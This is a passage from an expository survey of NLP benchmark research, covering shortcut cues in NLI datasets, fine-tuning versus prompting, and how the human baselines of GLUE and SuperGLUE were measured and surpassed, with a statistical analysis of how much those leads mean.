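Fine-tuning does seem to cause one kind of failure. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either by fine-tuning or by putting them in the prompt. One fact was "femp are more dangerous than glon", and they tested whether the model preferred "glon are less dangerous than femp" to the opposite claim. Because the words were invented, the model could not have learned the answer in pretraining.

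Prompting worked better than fine-tuning on these reversals and on simple syllogisms. The difference was largest on a set of fictional celebrities, where the training sentences gave a name and then a description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The prompted model was almost always right, while the fine-tuned model almost never was. The fine-tuned model chose names that had ended sentences in training, regardless of the description.

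The model and the facts were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from how the model received the facts. But the weakness isn't inherent in fine-tuning. When Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out reversals and other inferences from the facts and added these to the training data, fine-tuning did much better and in many cases outperformed prompting.

This doesn't contradict the OPT results. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model can use new facts flexibly, whereas Mosbach and colleagues tested whether it can apply a task learned from a few examples to different sentences.

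*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* compares the two methods using invented grammars that generate strings of symbols instead of ordinary language. The researchers gave 18 open models strings from one grammar. A model that had learned the grammar should assign a higher probability to a correct string than to one with a single error. Fine-tuning usually worked better than prompting on new strings from the same grammar. When the researchers changed some of the rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the grammar closest to the original. On MNLI, fine-tuning generalised better out of distribution. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement between earlier studies to unequal conditions, including different model sizes and fine-tuning that stopped after a single pass over the data.

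### Cues in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can contain cues too. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) put four labelled examples into a prompt and added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the ones with one label. They also added it to test items with a different label. On film reviews from SST-2, the accuracy of the 13-billion-weight OPT model fell from 96% to 62%. Adding the sentence only to the prompt or only to the test items made little difference, so the model had apparently linked the sentence to the label without any change to its weights.

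A cue in one of eight examples was enough to lower accuracy. Tang and colleagues report that larger models relied on cues more, but the trend isn't consistent. On product reviews, the added sentence lowered accuracy by 35 points for the largest OPT model and by 50 for the smallest. These models are old and the cue is artificial, but a more natural cue, the writing style of the examples, had a similar effect.

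Research from 2026 suggests that both causes still matter. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned three models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions. They then examined the change in each weight matrix:

ΔW = W after fine-tuning − W before fine-tuning

Singular value decomposition, a standard method, splits such a matrix into simple components and orders them by size. Keeping only the largest components reduced the accuracy gap due to a shortcut by up to a factor of five on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. This trimmed only the changes from fine-tuning, so fine-tuning must have contributed to the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii describe their evidence about the shortcut's location as preliminary.

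*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that does not change the model's weights. It makes several copies of an input, changes a known cue in each one, and combines the model's predictions. The method also worked for models prompted without any examples, which implies that they relied on the cues even without task-specific training.

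### How people wrote ANLI against models

Comparing datasets with more and fewer cues is one way to separate a dataset's contribution from a model's. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, designed ANLI to have fewer cues than SNLI and MNLI. Crowdworkers were given a short passage as the premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit a target label. An NLI model then predicted the pair's label. If the prediction matched the target, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If not, other people checked that the worker's label was correct.

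The test set included only checked items that the model had got wrong. This tends to exclude items with familiar cues, because the model would often correctly label a contradiction with an obvious "not", and the item would then be left out. The first round used the larger BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI. The second and third rounds used a group of RoBERTa models whose training data included items from the earlier rounds.

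Nie and colleagues checked the result by training RoBERTa on hypotheses alone. After training on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses, it scored 62% on MNLI but only 29% to 33% on the three ANLI rounds, where guessing would score 33%. MNLI's cues evidently don't help on ANLI. Adding ANLI's hypotheses to the training data raised the scores to 50%, 46% and 43%, so ANLI has some cues of its own.

A model might also do worse on ANLI than on MNLI for reasons unrelated to cues. ANLI's premises are passages of several sentences, and Nie and colleagues judged that 58% of a sample of items required reasoning from outside knowledge or additional facts. About 27% involved numbers or quantities.

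### Removing the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used both datasets to study why models still get many NLI items right when much of the text is missing. They deleted all the nouns, for instance, or shuffled the words. If the premise is "The dog slept on the sofa all afternoon" and the hypothesis is "The dog never left the garden", deleting the nouns leaves "The slept on the all" and "The never left the". A reader can no longer tell what happened, but "never" is still a cue for contradiction.

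Because models differ in their accuracy on intact items, the researchers calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged items − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance)

RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 87.8% on intact items and 72.8% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so R, the percentage of above-chance accuracy that remained without nouns, is 100 × 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72%.

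Damaged text also makes prompted models favour one answer. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items, and R calculated from its raw accuracy was only 22%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score over all items before picking the highest, which raised R to 49%. They couldn't do this for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7 because their providers don't return the scores.

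| System | MNLI, intact (%) | MNLI, R without nouns (%) | ANLI, intact (%) | ANLI, R without nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
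| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds, and the RoBERTa tested there was a larger version whose training data included ANLI. Fine-tuned RoBERTa had the highest figure on MNLI, but the OLMo models, which were only prompted, were close behind. If fine-tuning were the main reason models can do without the nouns, the prompted models should have lost much more than RoBERTa did. The results fit a property of the dataset better than an effect of fine-tuning.

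When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI pairs without nouns, its accuracy on such pairs rose from 72.8% to 77.7%. But putting five examples without nouns into a prompt helped the OLMo models no more than five intact ones did. Training on a large dataset evidently lets a model make better use of the information left after the nouns are removed.

### Whether the models had seen the items before

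MNLI has been public for years, so a model might recognise a damaged item from its pretraining text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used three indicators of such contamination:

- They hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. When the word didn't also occur elsewhere in the item, the model restored it about as often for ANLI as for MNLI.
- They measured how probable the models found the rarest words in each item. OLMo 3 32B found those in the first two ANLI rounds the most predictable, probably because the premises come from Wikipedia.
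- They searched for runs of 13 words from the items in the published pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round, but only 21% of MNLI's.

These findings do not fit the explanation that memorisation raised the figures on MNLI, since the models had probably seen more of ANLI's text. The researchers also compared items whose premises were in the OLMo data with items whose premises were not. Seven of the 80 comparisons across models and types of damage showed a reliable difference. These differences went in both directions, and chance alone would produce about four.

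The evidence for cues is stronger, but only for some models. A simple classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses divided the items into those it could label without the premise and those it couldn't. When the nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the items the classifier could label than on the others, and Qwen3.8-27B lost 2 points less. The advantage reversed when everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including words such as "not" and "never". GPT-4o, by contrast, lost 9.2 points more on the items the classifier could label. Most of the other models available only through a provider showed no reliable difference without nouns.

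### New items that no model could have seen

The most direct test used 368 new items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took the premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which were not among the models tested, wrote 168 hypotheses following MNLI's original instructions and 148 under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. The remaining 52 items paired sentences from old and new versions of the same article. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only the items on which everyone agreed with them.

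If memorisation explained the MNLI results, models should lose their advantage on new items in the same style. If cues explained the results, the advantage should remain on those items but shrink on items without cues.

| Model | No nouns: MNLI style, R (%) | No nouns: without cues, R (%) | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style, R (%) | Only nouns and verbs: without cues, R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
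| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

When the nouns were missing, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the items without cues. The reverse was true for the seven models tested with only nouns and verbs remaining. This reversal is what one would expect if function words such as "not" helped the models on the MNLI-style items. It is hard to explain by one set being easier than the other.

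The new items probably exaggerate the effect of cues, because the classifier given only the hypotheses got 65.5% of the MNLI-style items right, compared with 54.3% on MNLI itself. The sets are also small, and most items had a single annotator. All eight models answered the same items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

Cues also cannot fully explain the contrast between MNLI and ANLI. The classifier scored about 42% on the new items without cues, similar to its score on ANLI. Yet without nouns, the models kept 37% to 57% of their performance on these items, far more than most of them kept on ANLI. ANLI's longer premises and greater need for factual knowledge probably account for much of the remaining difference.

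Every model scored between 93% and 98% on intact items without cues, so the models could draw these inferences when no obvious cue was available. A high MNLI score alone doesn't show whether a model drew the inferences or used cues.

A model can also answer a question without part of the text because it learned the relevant facts during training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies a passage of evidence with each question. Without the evidence, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the most common answer, so the models were most likely using biomedical knowledge.

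### What the study leaves open

It remains unexplained why cues did not affect most of the hosted models on MNLI itself. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis can't rule out that these models had memorised MNLI, because the models' training data is secret. The models may also have used cues that the classifier doesn't detect, such as word overlap between premise and hypothesis.

It is also unclear how prompted models came to use MNLI's cues. Negation and contradiction may occur together often enough in ordinary text for models to learn the link there. But MNLI's training pairs are also public, and the searches covered only the test items. A prompted model whose pretraining data included thousands of labelled MNLI pairs would in effect have had some training on the task, so it would differ less from a fine-tuned model than it seems to.

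Grok 4.7 was the only model tested that reasons before answering, and its results differ from the others'. With nouns removed, it kept 43% of its above-chance performance on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. This may mean that reasoning makes a model less dependent on cues, but the figures come from one model and 400 items per task, so it is still unclear whether this holds for reasoning models in general. Sampling error alone could shift the MNLI figure by roughly 13 points either way. On the new MNLI-style items, Grok 4.7 lost 23 points less on those that the classifier could label from the hypothesis than on those it couldn't, a larger difference than for most of the other models.

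## The GLUE human baseline of 2019

Researchers who wrote in 2019 that a model had passed human level on GLUE were comparing it with a single score, 87.1. Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured this score in *Human vs. Muppet* to find out how much models could still improve on the benchmark. GLUE opened without human scores. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* (2019) reports that Bowman and a doctoral student added them in February 2019, four months after BERT was released with a score of 80.5.

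### How the study measured people

Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers through an online platform. For each task, a worker read short instructions and practised on 20 items, five to a page, with a button that revealed the gold labels. Workers who got less than 65% of the practice items right could not go on to the main task. This filter was weak, because workers could look at the gold labels and then change their answers, but Nangia and Bowman intended it only to encourage a reasonable effort. Pay averaged $7.60 an hour for the practice and $17 an hour for the main task.

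The instructions described each task in everyday terms. For CoLA, which tests grammar, workers judged whether a native English speaker had said the sentence.

The researchers drew 500 random items from each task's test set, except for the small Winograd task (WNLI), where they used 145. Five workers labelled each item, and the majority vote counted as the human answer. A majority vote usually scores higher than a typical individual would. For STS-B, where the answer is a number, the researchers averaged the workers' answers. GLUE's organisers then scored the results privately, because the website could not score a partial test set.

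The table lists the tasks by the amount of training data. Where a task has two metrics, it gives their average.

| Task | Training examples | People | BERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 634 | 95.9 | 65.1 | +30.8 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 93.6 | 70.1 | +23.5 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 83.6 | 87.4 | −3.8 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 92.7 | 87.1 | +5.6 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 66.4 | 60.5 | +5.9 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 97.8 | 94.9 | +2.9 |
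| QNLI | 105,000 | 91.2 | 92.7 | −1.5 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 70.0 | 80.7 | −10.7 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 92.4 | 86.3 | +6.1 |
| Average | | 87.1 | 80.5 | +6.6 |

People did better than BERT on six of the nine tasks, but nearly all of their overall lead came from WNLI and RTE, the two tasks with the least training data. On the other seven, people averaged about 85 and BERT about 84. RTE and MNLI test much the same judgement, and people did about equally well on both, but BERT scored 16 points lower on RTE than on MNLI. Nangia and Bowman attribute this to the size of the training sets. The best system at the time, an early version of Microsoft's MT-DNN, was trained on several tasks together and scored 85.1 on RTE.

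### Twenty examples against 364,000

BERT's largest lead over the human baseline was on QQP, the task of deciding whether two Quora questions ask the same thing. The gold labels for this task follow no obvious rule. In the sample that Nangia and Bowman print, "how to prepare for a job interview" and "how to prepare for one's first job interview" are labeled as the same question. But asking which European countries offer Indians mostly free university education is labeled as different from asking which countries offer Indian students free education.

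Nangia and Bowman had no access to the guidelines used to assign these labels, and they found it difficult to write short instructions that matched them. The workers therefore had to infer the standard from 20 examples, whereas BERT was fine-tuned on 364,000. To see how much this difference mattered, the researchers also fine-tuned BERT on smaller samples. All figures in the table are accuracies except the GLUE average.

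| | QQP | MRPC | QNLI | MNLI (matched) | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all training examples | 89.3 | 85.4 | 92.7 | 86.7 | 80.5 |
| BERT, at most 5,000 | 82.2 | 85.4 | 89.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| BERT, 1,000 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 86.6 | 66.5 | 70.7 |
| BERT, 500 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 85.7 | 61.8 | 68.5 |
| People, 20 practice items | 80.4 | 80.8 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 87.1 |

With 1,000 training examples, fifty times as many as the workers had, BERT scored below people on every GLUE task. Its lead on QQP had depended on the amount of training data. Some of what it learned from the additional examples was presumably Quora's labelling standard, but it also needed thousands of examples to learn the task itself. With the smaller training set, BERT lost even more accuracy on MNLI than on QQP, though MNLI's labels can't have been very hard to infer, since people scored 92% after reading the instructions.

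### Items on which all five workers agreed

Nangia and Bowman also compared scores on just the items that all five workers had labelled the same way. People averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points.

Requiring annotators to agree removes two kinds of item, those with unclear instructions and those that are difficult even for someone who understands the task. Nangia and Bowman reasoned that BERT, with its large training sets, should have trouble only with the second kind. On QQP, people's accuracy rose by 9 points and BERT's by 3, and the figures for MRPC were similar. They took this as evidence that imprecise instructions had lowered the human scores.

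The comparison favours people, though, because their agreement determined which items were included. Selecting items on which five BERT models agreed would probably have favoured BERT. On the QQP items where all five workers gave the same answer, that answer still differed from the gold label about one time in ten, and BERT scored 3 points higher than the workers. Either the labels followed a standard that the workers hadn't picked up, or a fair number of the labels were wrong.

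### Why the estimate was "conservative"

Nangia and Bowman called 87.1 a conservative estimate because the crowdworkers were not experts and had little training, so other people could probably do better. They had direct evidence of this for CoLA. In an earlier test by the dataset's creators, five linguistics doctoral students judged 200 sentences, and their majority vote scored 71.3, compared with 66.4 for the crowdworkers.

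The estimate pools five people's answers, so it best describes the combined performance of a small group of briefly trained crowdworkers. It is less conservative as an estimate of how well one person would do alone.

### The Winograd task

WNLI was the main reason people were still ahead of models in May 2019. It comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of problems about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. GLUE's version replaces the pronoun with one of the candidates, and the task is to decide whether the new sentence follows from the original.

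The right answer is "not entailed" for 65.1% of the test items, and in late May no system on the leaderboard had done better than always giving that answer. Some researchers blamed the dataset, and it does have a quirk. Wang and colleagues explain that some development items share a sentence with a training item but have the opposite label, so a model that memorises the 634 training examples can score below chance during development. Nangia and Bowman replied that people got 95.9% of the test items right, which suggests that the task was sound and that models were bad at learning from small datasets without simple cues.

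That same month, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, reported the first score above the majority class, 74.7%. They changed the question that the model had to answer. Instead of classifying a pair of sentences, their version of BERT hid the pronoun and compared how probable each candidate noun was in its place, which is close to what BERT does in pretraining. If c₁ is the right candidate and c₂ the wrong one in sentence s, training minimised:

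loss = −log P(c₁ | s) + α × max(0, log P(c₂ | s) − log P(c₁ | s) + β)

The first term rewards a high probability for the right noun. The second adds a penalty unless the right noun beats the wrong one by a margin β, and α sets the size of the penalty.

They also generated training data with a program that searched Wikipedia for sentences in which a noun occurs twice, hid the second occurrence and offered other nouns from the text as wrong answers. The program produced about 130 million examples, and they used 2.4 million of them. In a sample of 200, they judged 45% to be hard, about as many to be easy, and 8.5% to be unsolvable.

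| Training before the WNLI test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None, only the new question format | 65.8 |
| 2.4 million generated examples | 71.2 |
| About 1,300 pronoun problems from an existing dataset | 71.9 |
| Both | 74.7 |

By July, the best WNLI score was 90.4%. Wang and colleagues credit this rise to generated training data, but the new question format and better pretraining probably mattered at least as much. In the table, adding the generated examples to the existing problems raised the score by 2.8 points, or four of the 146 test items. *RoBERTa* (2019) reports 89.0% with no training sentences beyond WNLI's own. It used a similar question format, with wrong candidates that a program picked from the same sentences.

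The higher scores are also weak evidence of common sense. Kocijan and colleagues swapped the two parties in original Winograd sentences where the result still made sense, and their best model correctly changed its answer only 55% of the time. *WinoGrande* (2019) reports that BERT and RoBERTa models trained on the same existing dataset scored between chance and just under 60% on a larger and harder set of pronoun problems, filtered to remove cues. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) concludes that the successful systems had shown they could resolve pronouns in short passages, but not that they had common sense. Many researchers leave WNLI out of their GLUE results, which *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) describes as standard practice.

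### How models passed 87.1

The best GLUE score was 83.9 on 24 May 2019. On 6 June, Microsoft's MT-DNN reached 87.6, and the company attributed the latest improvement mainly to a new method for the WNLI task. The method raised the WNLI score from 65.1 to 89.0, a gain of 35 correct answers. Because all nine tasks count equally, this added 2.7 points to the GLUE average. Without that gain, MT-DNN would have scored 84.9 and stayed below the human baseline.

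The result also depended on the QQP scores. If the crowdworkers had known the labelling standard well enough to match BERT's score on that task, the human average would have been about 88.2, and MT-DNN would not have passed it.

By early July, XLNet had the top score, 88.4. It scored higher than people on four tasks (QQP, MRPC, QNLI and CoLA) and lower on the other five, so it was above human level on average but not on most tasks.

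The remaining gaps closed over the next few years. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) lists the top systems as of January 2022, when its own model led with 91.3. On each of the nine tasks, at least one listed system had beaten the human score, but no system had beaten it on all nine. Some of the margins mean very little. The leading model scored 97.9 on SST-2, compared with 97.8 for people, a difference of less than one item in the 500 that the crowdworkers labelled. Microsoft announced "human parity" on MNLI in *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining*, with 92.5 against 92.4 for people, although sampling error alone could shift the human figure by about two points either way.

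For WNLI, Zhong and colleagues had their model label the test items and then trained it further on those labels. It scored 97.9%, two percentage points above the human baseline, but the people who set that baseline had no comparable chance to learn from the test items.

### The diagnostic set

GLUE also includes a diagnostic set of 1,100 NLI items, which does not count towards the average. Its makers made small edits to natural sentences, so that the premise and hypothesis share most of their words. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse doesn't hold. Classifiers trained on SNLI or MNLI hypotheses alone scored near chance on these items, so the cues described earlier help little here.

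Entrants have to run their MNLI model on this set. In July 2019, the best systems scored 0.42 on a correlation measure where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.80. On MNLI itself, the same kind of model was then within about three points of the human score.

The two human scores are not equivalent, because the one here is the average score of six language-technology researchers who labelled 100 items. But their expertise probably doesn't explain the gap, since crowdworkers later got 0.77 on a simpler two-label version. Wang and colleagues also warn that the set covers hand-picked phenomena and is not meant to measure general performance. Progress on it was slower than on the main benchmark. *State-of-the-art Results on GLUE Benchmark* lists a diagnostic score of 0.53 for T5, whose GLUE average was 89.7.

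### Giving people and models the same examples

Nangia and Bowman never trained BERT on as few examples as their workers saw. *CLUES* (Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared people with models when both had 10, 20 or 30 examples. Besides SST-2 and MNLI, it includes two tasks that involve finding names in text (CoNLL03 and WikiANN) and two that test reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0 and ReCoRD).

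Three new workers took each version of each task. They saw the right answer after each practice item and could not change their own answer afterwards. The human score is the average of the three workers' scores, not a majority vote. Models trained on five different samples of examples, and the table gives their average scores. The first three columns of scores are for 20 examples, the number that Nangia and Bowman used.

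| Task | People | BERT (larger version), ordinary fine-tuning | Best model | Best model, all training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 83.0 | 55.5 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| MNLI | 78.6 | 28.2 | 60.7 | 88.1 |
| CoNLL03 | 89.7 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 93.6 |
| WikiANN | 83.5 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 76.4 | 35.8 | 44.4 | 90.0 |
| ReCoRD | 94.2 | 11.8 | 16.8 | 80.7 |

With all the training data, the best model beat people on every task except ReCoRD. With 20 examples, people were far ahead on every task except SST-2, where prompted GPT-3 did best. The models scored 51.3 on CoNLL03, the same as a system that always answers that the text contains no names of the kind requested.

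Some of the gap comes from the training method. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a new output layer from scratch, which is hard with 20 examples. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried fine-tuning models to fill in a missing word, as in pretraining. This raised RoBERTa's score from 52.3 to 89.0 on SST-2 and from 33.4 to 58.6 on MNLI. The low-data BERT runs of 2019 therefore probably understated what a pretrained model could learn from a few hundred examples. Even with the better method, models still scored well below people on MNLI.

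The human scores in *CLUES* are less reliable than the size of the gaps might suggest. On MNLI, people scored 64.4 with no examples, 78.1 with ten and 69.4 with thirty. More examples are unlikely to have made people worse, so the drop probably reflects differences between groups of only three workers. People in the GLUE study had scored 92 on MNLI and 98 on SST-2 after the same 20 practice items. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest the difference may come from the workers, the metric or the majority vote. A model that scored 85% on MNLI would therefore be below the human level measured in the GLUE study but above the one in *CLUES*.

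Newer models need far fewer examples in the prompt. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests, prompting alone gave OLMo 3 32B a higher MNLI score than any group of workers in *CLUES*, though the model may have seen labelled MNLI pairs in pretraining.

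## SuperGLUE and the claim of superhuman understanding

By June 2019, models scored as well as people on GLUE, so Wang and colleagues designed SuperGLUE as a benchmark on which people would again score higher. They looked for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but that BERT did poorly on.

### The tasks that did not qualify

Wang and colleagues also published scores for some of the tasks they dropped. These are accuracy or F1, depending on the task.

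| Dropped task | What the system decides | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki | whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same | 84 | 91.9 |
| Quora Insincere Questions | whether a question is a sincere one | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| GAP | which of two people a pronoun refers to, if either | 94.9 | 91.0 |
| Ultra-Fine Entity Typing | whether a description fits a word or phrase | 60.2 | 55.0 |
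| Query Well-Formedness | whether a search query is a well-formed question | 88.4 | 82.3 |

BERT scored higher than the human annotators on PAWS-Wiki and, very narrowly, on the Quora task. People did better on the other three, but not by enough for Wang and colleagues' purposes. On the eight tasks they kept, people led BERT by an average of 21 points. Including the five they left out would have reduced that lead to about 13.

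The human score of 89.8 therefore measures how well people do on tasks chosen because BERT did badly on them. It is a fairly demanding target, since the benchmark leaves out tasks on which models were already ahead. But some of the chosen tasks were hard for BERT partly because they have so little training data. CB, COPA and WSC have between 250 and 554 training examples each, and on WSC BERT scored 64.3%, slightly less than a system that always gives the most common answer. Better pretraining could quickly close gaps caused by a lack of training data.

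### One average from five studies

Wang and colleagues hired crowdworkers to measure human performance on BoolQ, CB, COPA and WSC. The workers practised on up to 30 items per task and could check the gold label after each answer. Only those who scored at or above the median went on to the test items, a stricter filter than the 65% threshold in the GLUE study. Wang and colleagues took the RTE score from the GLUE study, and the scores for WiC, MultiRC and ReCoRD from the papers that introduced those datasets.

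*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) compared these procedures in an audit of claims about natural language understanding (NLU). The table combines the paper's findings with the human scores and gives the average for tasks with two metrics.

| Task | Human score | Items people answered | Items systems answered | How the answers became one score | Hourly pay |
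|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 100 | 3,245 | majority of five | $23.75 |
| CB | 97.4 | 100 | 250 | majority of five | $23.75 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 100 | 500 | majority of five | $23.75 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 146 | 146 | majority of five | $23.75 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 500 | 3,000 | majority of five | $17.00 |
| MultiRC | 66.9 | 166 | 166 | majority of four | not stated |
| WiC | 80.0 | 300 | 1,400 | average of individual scores | not stated |
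| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | not stated | $3.60 |

The low MultiRC figure combines two very different scores. People got an F1 of 81.8 on individual candidate answers but labelled every candidate correctly for only 51.9% of the questions. Wang and colleagues note that this human score comes from a smaller version of the test set than SuperGLUE uses, so people may not have answered all the items that systems did.

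Some choices behind these scores favoured people. For CB, Wang and colleagues kept only items with more than 80% agreement among the original annotators, which removed many ambiguous items that people would have got wrong.

### The systems that passed 89.8

Google's T5, a model with 11 billion weights, came within half a point of the human score. CodeSOTA's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a record of both leaderboards, dates T5's score of 89.3 to October 2019. An extended version, T5 + Meena, reached 90.2 on 5 January 2021, according to Endicott in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*. Microsoft's DeBERTa took first place the next day with 90.3.

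DeBERTa has BERT's general design but represents each word's content and position separately. He, Liu and colleagues (2020) report in *DeBERTa* that a single model with 1.5 billion weights scored 89.9. The 90.3 came from an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. They describe the ensemble as beating the human baseline "by a decent margin".

Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI", but added that the model was "by no means reaching the human-level intelligence of NLU", explaining that people can solve a new task with little or no demonstration. HotHardware's headline, *Microsoft AI Surpasses Humans In Natural Language Understanding With SuperGLUE Benchmark*, omitted that qualification. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* included it, along with a comment from Samuel Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's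 creators, that the benchmark could detect little further progress.

The task scores are less one-sided than the headlines. The systems' scores are from the leaderboard, as copied by Shavrina and Malykh (2021) in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*.

| Task | People | T5 | DeBERTa ensemble | DeBERTa minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 91.2 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| CB | 97.4 | 95.4 | 96.7 | −0.7 |
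| COPA | 100.0 | 94.8 | 98.4 | −1.6 |
| MultiRC | 66.9 | 75.7 | 76.0 | +9.1 |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 93.8 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 92.5 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.5 | −2.5 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 93.8 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| Average | 89.8 | 89.3 | 90.3 | +0.5 |

People scored higher than DeBERTa on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa leads overall, but without MultiRC people would be ahead, 93.1 to 92.3.

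Later systems raised the top score slowly. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 reached 90.6 in July 2021, Google's ST-MoE-32B reached 91.2 in February 2022, and Vega v2, from the Chinese company JD, reached 91.3 in October 2022. By then, the human baseline ranked eighth. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022), the report on Vega v2, says the team aimed to get more out of the pretraining data instead of simply making the model larger. With MultiRC excluded, Vega v2 would lead the human baseline by only half a point, and ST-MoE-32B would be level with it.

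CodeSOTA lists no meaningful new SuperGLUE entries after late 2022 and describes the benchmark as effectively retired. The developers of the leading large models don't submit them, so the top scores reflect the fine-tuned systems of 2022 rather than today's best models.

### How much a half-point lead means

One of the audit's main objections is that people and systems answered different items on most of the tasks. On BoolQ, people answered only 3% of the items that systems did. This is not unfair in itself, because a random sample is as likely to be too easy as too hard. But a score from a small sample is imprecise, and the standard error measures by how much. If people get a share p of n randomly chosen items right, it is:

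standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 90% accuracy on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points. About a third of such samples would give a human score more than 3 points away from what people would have scored on the full test set.

An average over several tasks is more precise because some of the errors cancel out. If s₁ to s₈ are the standard errors for the eight tasks, then:

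standard error of the average = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₈²) / 8

If every task had a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of the average would be 1.1 points. The actual figure is lower because people answered much larger samples on some tasks. According to the audit, they answered every item in MultiRC, ReCoRD and WSC, so comparisons on those particular test sets have no sampling error. The standard error is about 3.1 points for BoolQ, 1.6 for CB, 1.1 for RTE and 2.3 for WiC.

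For COPA, the formula gives a standard error of zero because people made no mistakes. This understates the uncertainty, since people with a true accuracy of 97% would get all 100 items right about one time in twenty. Even with COPA's standard error set to zero, the standard error of the average is √(3.1² + 1.6² + 1.1² + 2.3²) / 8, or about 0.5 points.

DeBERTa's lead was therefore about as large as one standard error. If people and DeBERTa were equally good on the full test sets, the choice of items given to people would still produce a lead at least this large about one time in six. The single model's lead of 0.1 points is far too small to be evidence of a real difference. Vega v2's lead of 1.5 points is nearly three standard errors, so small samples probably don't explain it.

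These figures don't include differences between groups of workers. In *CLUES*, the scores of small groups of workers differed by nearly nine points on MNLI, although the groups also had different numbers of practice examples.

### Voting, averaging and pay

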